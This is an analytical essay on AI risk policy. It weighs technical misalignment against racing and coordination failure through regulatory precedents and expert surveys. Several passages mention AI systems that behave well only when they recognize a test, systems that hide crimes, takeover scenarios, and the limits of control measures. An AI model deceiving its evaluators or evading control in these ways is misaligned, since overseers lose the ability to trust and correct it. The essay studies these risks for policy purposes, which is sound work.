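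Adoption of AI is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because practicing on real roads put people at risk.

If this is right, regulators have time to deal with races, as they have before. Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, mines, steamboats and early aviation as industries where competition reduced safety. In each case, companies could leave others to pay for the harm, and customers couldn't easily tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

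Suppose a steamboat owner can save $1,000 a year by skipping boiler inspections, and that this adds a 1 percent yearly chance of an explosion. The explosion would cost him a $50,000 boat and his passengers $500,000. His own expected loss is $500, so he skips the inspections, and his rivals have to do the same to match his fares. If a court makes him pay for the passengers' losses too, his expected loss is $5,500 and he inspects the boiler. This liability is equivalent to raising *L* in the two-developer game until rushing is no longer worthwhile.

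Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is easier than most AI safety researchers believe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't even seem particularly hard. They have in mind tools engineers already use, such as audits, monitors, automatic shutoffs, and giving each program access only to what it needs.

### Resilience instead of restriction

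Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against misuse, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would put the main defenses outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They would screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

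They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can get powerful AI. They think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave a few companies in charge, so that one flaw or one stolen model could undo the whole defense.

Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not this one. They report that in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concluded that AI is not normal because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They also conceded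 that the United States government is bad at the patient, cooperative policymaking that resilience requires.

They still prefer resilience. Governments could control nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. If restrictions give governments only a few months before an open model catches up, governments should use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. Epoch's estimate that open models trail by about four months supports them on this point.

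The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to accommodate. Their guide says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the attack came during a test, before any customer had used the main model involved. They could answer that ordinary controls, which OpenAI had failed to apply, would have stopped it, and that is largely right. But this answer replaces the claim that society has decades to adjust with the claim that a few laboratories will apply known precautions every time, which proponents of the coordination-centered view doubt.

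*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, disputes nearly every step of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, including slow adoption and the adequacy of control without alignment. *AI is not normal technology* objects more narrowly. It accepts that their policies may be right, but argues that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will resemble those of past technologies. Electricity is a good guide only if AI stays similar to it in the ways that matter, and AI, unlike an electric motor, might help design better versions of itself.

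### An optimist who rejects the risk

The psychologist Steven Pinker holds a different position, which people often confuse with this one. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that discussions of AI as an existential threat are cut off from what is known about evolution, the mind, society and the history of technology, and that they depend on one doubtful assumption after another. The blogger calls him harsh but largely agrees.

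Pinker's central argument is that no machine could be all-knowing. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) quotes him as saying that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that his own argument doesn't depend on such a machine. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people, which is enough to worry about. He also accuses Pinker of having doubted further progress at each stage since 2019.

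Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Pinker's suspicion of "superintelligence", which they consider incoherent as people usually define it. But they take catastrophic misuse and accidents seriously and want governments to prepare for them. If Pinker is right, a weak regulator does no existential harm because there is no existential danger to prevent, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the outcome depends on whether regulators, companies and hospitals do their jobs. Their position is therefore closer to the coordination-centered view than to Pinker's. Like proponents of that view, they blame institutions for bad outcomes, but the two sides disagree about how bad those outcomes could get and how well institutions usually perform.

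### What made care pay

Aviation is the best precedent for the optimists. Early American aircraft makers asked the federal government to regulate them because frequent crashes were scaring away customers, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt (2020) found little evidence of a race to the bottom in the aviation industry's use of AI, and some evidence of a slow race to the top.

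Self-driving cars are a closer match, because the product is itself a form of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the careful one, Waymo, did best and leads in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after a fatal crash in 2018. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and its owner, General Motors, eventually gave up on robotaxis. Tesla had also been aggressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how that would affect the company.

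On this view, safety caused the difference in the companies' success. Four companies are too few to prove this, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company that could afford to be patient. The Cruise case is the strongest part of the argument because the mechanism is visible. A regulator already had the power to withdraw a permit and used it when a person was hurt.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media is a case where TikTok pushed its competitors toward algorithmic feeds, market forces didn't protect users and regulators were slow. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do, so no single event has damaged a company's reputation the way a crash damages an airline's.

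| Industry | How people notice harm | Who pays for it | What customers can do | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Wreckage, followed by an official investigation | Airlines, manufacturers and their insurers | Fly with a competitor | Decades, from crashes that each killed at most hundreds |
| Self-driving cars | A crash in a public street | The company, which can also lose its permit | Take another taxi | About two decades, with small test fleets |
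| Social media | Contested statistics | Mostly the users | Leave, and lose touch with their contacts | Little, since companies can change a feed overnight |
| The strongest AI models | Sometimes late or never; OpenAI took eight days to notice the July break-in | The company for small harms, but nobody could pay for the largest | Switch easily, but without seeing what happens in the laboratory | A few months between models |

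Frontier AI sits between cars and social media in this table. Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked and said so publicly, much as a car crash would be noticed and reported. A model that gradually changed what millions of people believe would be more like social media feeds. Companies also sell AI to other businesses, which are demanding repeat customers, so AI companies probably do lose business when their systems delete files or invent facts, but not when they run a dangerous experiment that customers never hear about.

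Governments' need for time to learn is easy to underrate. Congress passed a steamboat law in 1838 that largely failed, and it did not pass an effective one until 1852, after boilers had been exploding on American rivers for decades. The country could survive the first law's failure because a boiler explosion killed people on only one boat.

### Speed and harm that cannot be undone

Governments take years to write rules, while AI companies release models every few months. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in roughly the same period. But California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits about three weeks after a serious crash. A regulator can act quickly if a legislature has already given it the power to withdraw permits,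 but in most of the world no official has that power over training runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly note that new AI capabilities now reach everyone at once, whereas early internet users had years to get used to the technology before they could afford it at home. They argue that this makes adoption feel much faster than it is, since most people decide not to use a given tool. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole but less reassuring about laboratories, which adopt their own models immediately and, if METR's estimate is right, are already using them to speed up their research.

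Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time that slow adoption provides, while the AI Futures Project thinks governments won't have enough time unless they slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify.

The process that made other industries safe fails when harm can't be undone. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by economists that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 468*, models this with two companies competing to improve a technology. As they compete, they raise the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' earnings. Coordination in the model depends mainly on some openness about each company's progress and on each company being able to see the other as trustworthy and rational.

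The risk of permanent harm should make a company more careful. Suppose a company earns 1 a year and values each year's earnings at 90 percent of the previous year's, so that its future is worth 10. A 5 percent risk each year of losing one year's earnings lowers that value to about 9.5, while the same risk of losing all future earnings lowers it to about 6.9. Even a purely selfish company would therefore be making a mistake if it ignored such a large danger.

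But the selfish calculation leaves out the harm to everybody else, and liability, the usual remedy, fails for the largest disasters. If a disaster killed ten million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion. No company could pay more than a small fraction of that, and once damages exceed what a company can pay, further deaths cost its owners nothing more. Liability made the steamboat owner careful because he could pay. For the worst outcomes, governments would have to rely on rules that apply beforehand, such as licenses and inspections.

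Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the worst outcomes are speculative. They compare AI takeover to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100 percent, and further measurements settled which. They think research can settle the question of AI takeover in a similar way. They also think a system that took orders too literally would fail at early, harmless tasks and so never be given important ones.

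The asteroid comparison helps them less than they suggest, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without bringing it closer, whereas some questions about very capable AI may be answerable only by building it. The argument about early jobs works well for clumsy systems but badly for a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that better tools will help to solve. The outside tests of Astra suggest that engineers had not solved it by the autumn of 2026.

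### Rival states and dependent regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason why racing each other would make countries careless, because the country that deploys a faulty system suffers most of the accidents. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. The example is good but imperfect, since fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe. An AI agent with an internet connection can do harm abroad as easily as at home. Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

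They also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a fair limit for one essay, but it means their argument doesn't address Critch's Flash War or the fear that a rival's lead in AI will become a lead in weapons.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that sorts races between two powers into four kinds. Either both pause, both race, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to think that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting off its supply of chips doesn't end it. Sharing evidence of accidents with a rival could therefore be more useful than it sounds.

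Verification is the larger difficulty. The same article notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody can see from outside whether a data center is training a stronger model or answering users' questions. This makes AI harder to verify than most things governments regulate, though not all, since inspectors have also had to check chemical and biological laboratories.

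Regulators' dependence on the companies they regulate is the most familiar of the four problems. The economist George Stigler argued more than 50 years ago that industries tend to acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Aviation, the optimists' best case, is also the clearest example of the danger. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which the company was hurrying to market to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane until Boeing had fixed it. Even an industry with an excellent record can slip back under pressure, and aviation recovered because the accidents were visible and the rest of society survived them.

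Critics of the developers' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 also feared regulatory capture. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant firms should set the rules for the world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that companies that want to slow down don't need anyone's permission. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-wide body that would test the strongest models before release. The quality of such a body would depend on who paid its staff and whether it could block a release. Governments currently learn much of what they know about the strongest models from the companies that build them, and METR had to leave out evidence that Anthropic wanted to keep private. This dependence on the companies weakens the optimists' case for trusting regulators, but it doesn't show that AI is a new kind of problem.

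### What governments had done

By December 2026, governments had passed some binding rules, but the agreements aimed most directly at the race were voluntary.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Position by December 2026 | Which side it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The Commission could enforce them from August 2026 | Optimists, if the Commission uses its powers |
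| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Yes, but later | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Coordination-centered view |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Optimists, modestly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 | Neither yet |
| Illinois laws on AI in hiring and therapy | Yes | In force | Optimists, for ordinary harms |
| White House accord | No | Six companies signed in September 2026 | Coordination-centered view |
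| US–China dialogue | No | Announced in September 2026 | Neither yet |

The European rules are the strongest. The Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, require its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in sales, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, enough for its board to take seriously. But in December these powers were only four months old and had little record.

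Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI in particular sectors. From their point of view, Europe postponed the wrong part of its AI Act, the high-risk rules that do this for areas such as hiring and credit. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest. This delays the ordinary, sector-by-sector approach in the place that had done the most to put it into law.

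Illinois has passed laws of this kind. One forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and another forbids companies to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Both address harms that courts and inspectors know how to recognize, and neither addresses extinction.

California's SB 53 does concern catastrophe. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection as useful whichever side is right about AI. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a negligible sum for a leading company. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, although the law separately covers some cases in which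 a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report it.

New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties with higher fines for repeat offenders, but most of it does not take effect before January 2027. Amodei has pointed to both state laws as the right place to start, since transparency would give lawmakers the evidence for stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that his proposals seem written for a different world from the one he warns about. Both can be right, because transparency is a sensible first step if there is time for a second. The two sides disagree about how quickly the second step should come. The federal government may also delay that step, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

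Trump has preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies will have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. A few days later he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI taskforce, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, called an excellent pick. A capable official can do a lot with informal pressure, but Clayton can't fine anyone under the accord. Leaders of some of the signatories had said in September that the industry was moving too fast, but without penalties, none of the companies has much assurance that the others will comply. The pact in Alexander's polluted lake has the same weakness, but here a company can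 also break its word without anyone outside finding out.

The United States and China announced on September 25 that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. Neither accepted any limit on what it builds. China had been suspicious of the American developers' proposals, calling them a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In the Leuven model, talks could help if both countries want to pause but fear being cheated, or if shared evidence of accidents makes the country that is behind more afraid of a catastrophe. They would do little if each country expects to win everything by finishing first, and American officials had publicly described the race in roughly those terms.

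None of these measures clearly gives officials the power to stop a dangerous test inside a laboratory, where the most serious incident of 2026 happened. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, so officials may at least read about such a danger in advance.

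## What do surveys say about technical failure and coordination failure?

Knowing whether experts who fear an AI catastrophe expect alignment or institutions to fail would help governments decide where to direct their limited money and attention. Surveys of AI researchers answer this only partly, because most measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is but not what they think would cause it.

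### Numbers without causes

The best-known survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives the newest results. In December 2024 the organizers emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and the organizers analyzed 1,580 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. They did not publish the results until September 2026.

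Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. This wording covers catastrophes caused by a war between AI-equipped states, a rogue superintelligence or a Production Web, so people who expect different disasters can give the same probability.

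The 2023 survey also asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could end in disaster. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since different people answered the two versions, but the change of wording moved the median as much as the year between the 2023 and 2024 surveys did. People might be unable to control a system because nobody knows how or because nobody paid for the controls, so even the narrower question doesn't separate technical failure from coordination failure.

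In the newest round, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread. Between 69 and 72 percent were as concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers seem to worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals, but someone can worry a lot about false information without expecting it to end civilization.

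Other polls have similar limits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 70 percent. Any event of that size would count, whether it was a terrorist attack or a factory accident.

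Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Most of them thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. This is ambiguous support for the coordination-centered view, because "how people use AI" includes use by terrorists as well as by hurried companies. Nearly two thirds of the researchers also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

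### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool people can control, while others saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

This disagreement is about machines and hardly involves institutions. The statement in Field's survey that comes closest to involving them is that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 35 percent agreed with it. Someone could disagree because a clever system would prevent the shutdown, because a company wouldn't want to lose the revenue, or because people had come to depend on the system for food, as in the Production Web. Field's figures don't separate the first reason from the other two.

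Some respondents raised the missing subject of structural failure themselves. When asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that slowly accumulate. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. It also doesn't establish that familiarity reduces skepticism, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

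### Five scenarios and a remainder

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came much closer to asking about causes. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible:

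- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically (the sudden ending of Christiano's *What failure looks like*).
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about (the slow ending).
- AI makes a war between humans possible or much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
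- Something else happens.

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "something else". These medians match Alexander's summary that respondents thought the five about equally likely, but few individuals thought so. Almost everyone gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent.

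The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50 percent, although the medians for the individual scenarios add up to less than 40. This can happen when people favor different scenarios. Suppose three people each give 40 percent to a different scenario and 5 percent to each of the other two. Each person's total is 50 percent, but the median for every scenario is 5, so the medians add up to only 15.

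The respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). Clarke and his co-authors asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so this low confidence came from people who had given the subject some thought.

### Which side does the slow ending belong to?

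Among these answers, the slow ending is hard to classify as a technical or a coordination failure. Christiano blamed it on unsolved intent alignment, which makes it a technical failure. But if the police force in his story is content with fewer complaints, however its AI achieves this, the AI has done what its user wanted. In that case, the fault lies with the force's choice of target and with whatever stops society from correcting it.

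The choice matters a great deal. The mean answers were between 15 and 18 percent for each named scenario and 25 percent for "something else". Rounding the five down to 15 percent each makes the total exactly 100, and the split then depends on how one counts:

| Slow ending counts as | "Something else" counts as | Technical | Coordination | Misuse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Unclear | 45% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
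| Coordination | Unclear | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Technical | Technical | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Coordination | Coordination | 30% | 55% | 15% | 0% |

The same answers can therefore make technical failure seem more than four times as likely as coordination failure, or only about half as likely. This calculation also assumes that takeover by a single system is a purely technical failure, but the scenario's wording could also cover a laboratory that knew how to align the system and skipped the work to beat a rival.

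Critch published his Production Web story in 2021, after the survey had closed, so respondents who feared something like it had to put it under "something else" or stretch the slow ending to cover it. "Something else" had the highest median of any option. Some respondents described what they meant, and Clarke and his co-authors say most of these scenarios had no public write-up at the time.

One reader concluded from the results that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke and his co-authors doubted this, replying that respondents were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlap, and that some kinds of better cooperation would probably make both misalignment and war less likely.

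### Too little research, or disobedient systems

In May 2021 a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean was about 30 percent. The second asked how likely this was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40 percent.

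The question about deployers' intentions concerns the immediate cause of the disaster. The question about research concerns a remedy. Respondents compare the real future with one in which humanity had made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand excellent researchers working for 200 years. If someone discovers a good alignment method and a hurried company ignores it, the resulting disaster counts as AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, but arguably not as too little research. The gap between the answers to the two questions might therefore seem to measure coordination failure.

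The respondents' own explanations show that it doesn't:

| Too little research | Disobedient systems | Respondent's reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | The people who build AI might not follow what the research recommends |
| 26% | 66% | The builder might apply a solution badly, competition might make safety too costly, or alignment might be impossible |
| 20% | 90% | Research is necessary, but much more than research is needed |
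| 73% | 70% | Some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions |
| 10% | 5% | A large enough research effort might also fix coordination failures |

The respondent who answered 26 and 66 percent attributed the 40-point gap to both competition and the impossibility of alignment, which are what the two camps disagree about. Another respondent pointed out that a civilization willing to stop and do so much research would have enough slack to avoid most of the danger anyway. If so, the question about research partly measures patience, which is a matter of coordination.

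Neither question covers a catastrophe in which every AI system obeys its deployers. One respondent pointed out that deployers may want terrible things, so it could be good if their systems disobeyed them. This respondent answered 56 percent to the question about intentions, but would have answered 38 percent if it had to be taken literally.

MIRI's staff made up about 15 percent of the people asked and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly overrepresented. In 2017, the researcher who ran the survey had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim much like the one about research. In the survey, 58 percent did, though the comparison included only 19 people.

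### Where competition ranks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked explicitly about competition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks by dividing 100 points among five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

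| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with practical safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Competition thus tied for the most severe risk, but the experts thought it about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe. It also looked slightly easier to reduce, since practical measures lowered its estimated chance of catastrophe by 10 points, compared with 8 for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that such differences may arise only because some risks started with higher estimates.

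The two rows also overlap. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, so a disaster caused by a misaligned model that a company rushed to release would fit under both headings. The two figures therefore can't be added together, and neither can be treated as the share of catastrophes that one cause would produce.

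"Catastrophic" also had a much lower threshold here than in the debate about extinction. It covered any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. An expert could expect AI races to cause a catastrophe by this definition and still think extinction very unlikely.

Experts rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, so specialists in AI races probably strongly influenced the figures for competition. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent chose power centralization, and competition didn't make the top five. Non-specialists may underrate competition, or specialists may overrate it.

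### Who answers

Survey results can depend more on who answers than on the question's wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study by a group at Harvard, adapted the question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey for people attending a public event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers. The wording differed a little and two years had passed, but most of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

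The same effect can distort a survey of experts. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the 90 percent of invitees who didn't respond were half as likely to give such an answer, the figure for everyone invited would be about 28 percent. In 2023, the organizers found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out that the more worried researchers within each group replied more often.

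Specialists are easier to survey, but it is harder to get a representative sample of them. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, and slightly favored putting less into misaligned AI. Only 15 percent listed technical safety research among the three areas most in need of much more money and staff.

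The question was where the next effort should go, so the answers do not show that the guests rejected the technical camp's view. Someone who thought misalignment the greatest danger might still prefer to put that effort into a neglected area. Seizing power is also a deliberate act, which makes it closer to misuse than to a coordination failure. One critic added that the organizers had drawn the guests from a single circle and sent them essays about this danger beforehand. An organizer replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays.

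Many matching answers don't add much evidence if the respondents all learned from the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. It cautions that their answers likely reflect published expert polls and the choices developers made in training. Human experts also read those polls, so their answers may not be fully independent either.

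### A question that would separate them

Like the surveys, well-known individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually aren't broken down by cause. Field cites two such estimates, Roman Yampolskiy's of 99 percent and Yann LeCun's of close to zero.

Critch and Davidson separated the causes, at least roughly. Critch's 2024 forecast gave 35 percent to an early loss of control and 50 percent to the slow economic route, which makes the slow route about 1.4 times as likely. Davidson thought a general loss of power even if alignment is solved was only about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They weren't describing quite the same event, because Critch's slow route doesn't require perfect alignment, but a more than tenfold difference between their ratios is hard to explain by definitions alone.

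Even Critch's numbers leave something out. His 35 percent covers laboratories that didn't know how to control their systems as well as laboratories that knew and didn't bother. A survey could ask about this directly by having respondents suppose that a catastrophe has happened, as Clarke and his co-authors did, and divide 100 points among these explanations:

1. The systems that did the decisive harm weren't trying to do what their developers or users wanted, and nobody knew a workable way to make them.
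2. The systems weren't trying to do what their developers or users wanted. A workable method existed, but the developers skipped it or applied it badly.
3. The systems were trying to do what their users wanted, and some of those users intended the catastrophe.
4. The systems were trying to do what their users wanted, and nobody intended the catastrophe.
5. None of these.

Technical pessimists should put most of their points on explanation 1, and people who hold the coordination-centered view should put most of theirs on 2 and 4. The Flash War belongs under 4, as does the police force that was content with fewer complaints. A system that hid crimes from a force that wanted to know about them would fall under 1 or 2. "Workable" would need a definition, for instance a method that delays a model by no more than six months.

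Explanation 1 still has a difficulty, because a respondent who expects alignment research to take decades could fairly blame whoever didn't wait for it. So the survey should also ask for the overall chance of a catastrophe, and then for the chance after each of two changes. In the first, every developer gets a free, reliable method for aligning any system, while competition continues as before. In the second, the leading companies and governments can make unbreakable agreements, but alignment research gets no extra help. These agreements would have to end after a fixed period, such as twenty years. Otherwise someone pessimistic about alignment could assume that the world would never build dangerous AI, and would give the same answer as someone who thinks coordination is the whole problem.

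Suppose someone puts the risk at 30 percent overall, 12 percent with the free method and 8 percent with the agreements. The method removes 18 points of risk and the agreements remove 22. These add up to 40, which is 10 more than the total risk, so at least 10 points must be catastrophes that either remedy alone would prevent, assuming that neither creates new dangers. Answers like these would give a minimum for how much of the risk requires both failures at once, as Shah says many stories do. Dividing the risk into shares cannot show this overlap.

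None of the surveys above includes these questions, probably for several reasons. The large ones go to thousands of machine learning researchers, and a third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, so they couldn't say much about whether a workable method had existed. Experts in the Delphi study already had to rate 24 risks in several ways, and finer distinctions would have made the study longer. In 2020, Clarke and his co-authors chose the scenarios that people had discussed most, and those mostly described how a disaster would unfold rather than what would have stopped it.

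The question would also need a trial run, in which researchers could give a few dozen specialists the Production Web story and ask them to choose an explanation. Christiano would probably choose 1 or 2, since he thinks a company that won't stop when its owners ask is misaligned, and Critch would probably choose 4. If people who agree about everything that happens in the story still choose different explanations, the survey would be measuring how they use the word "wanted".
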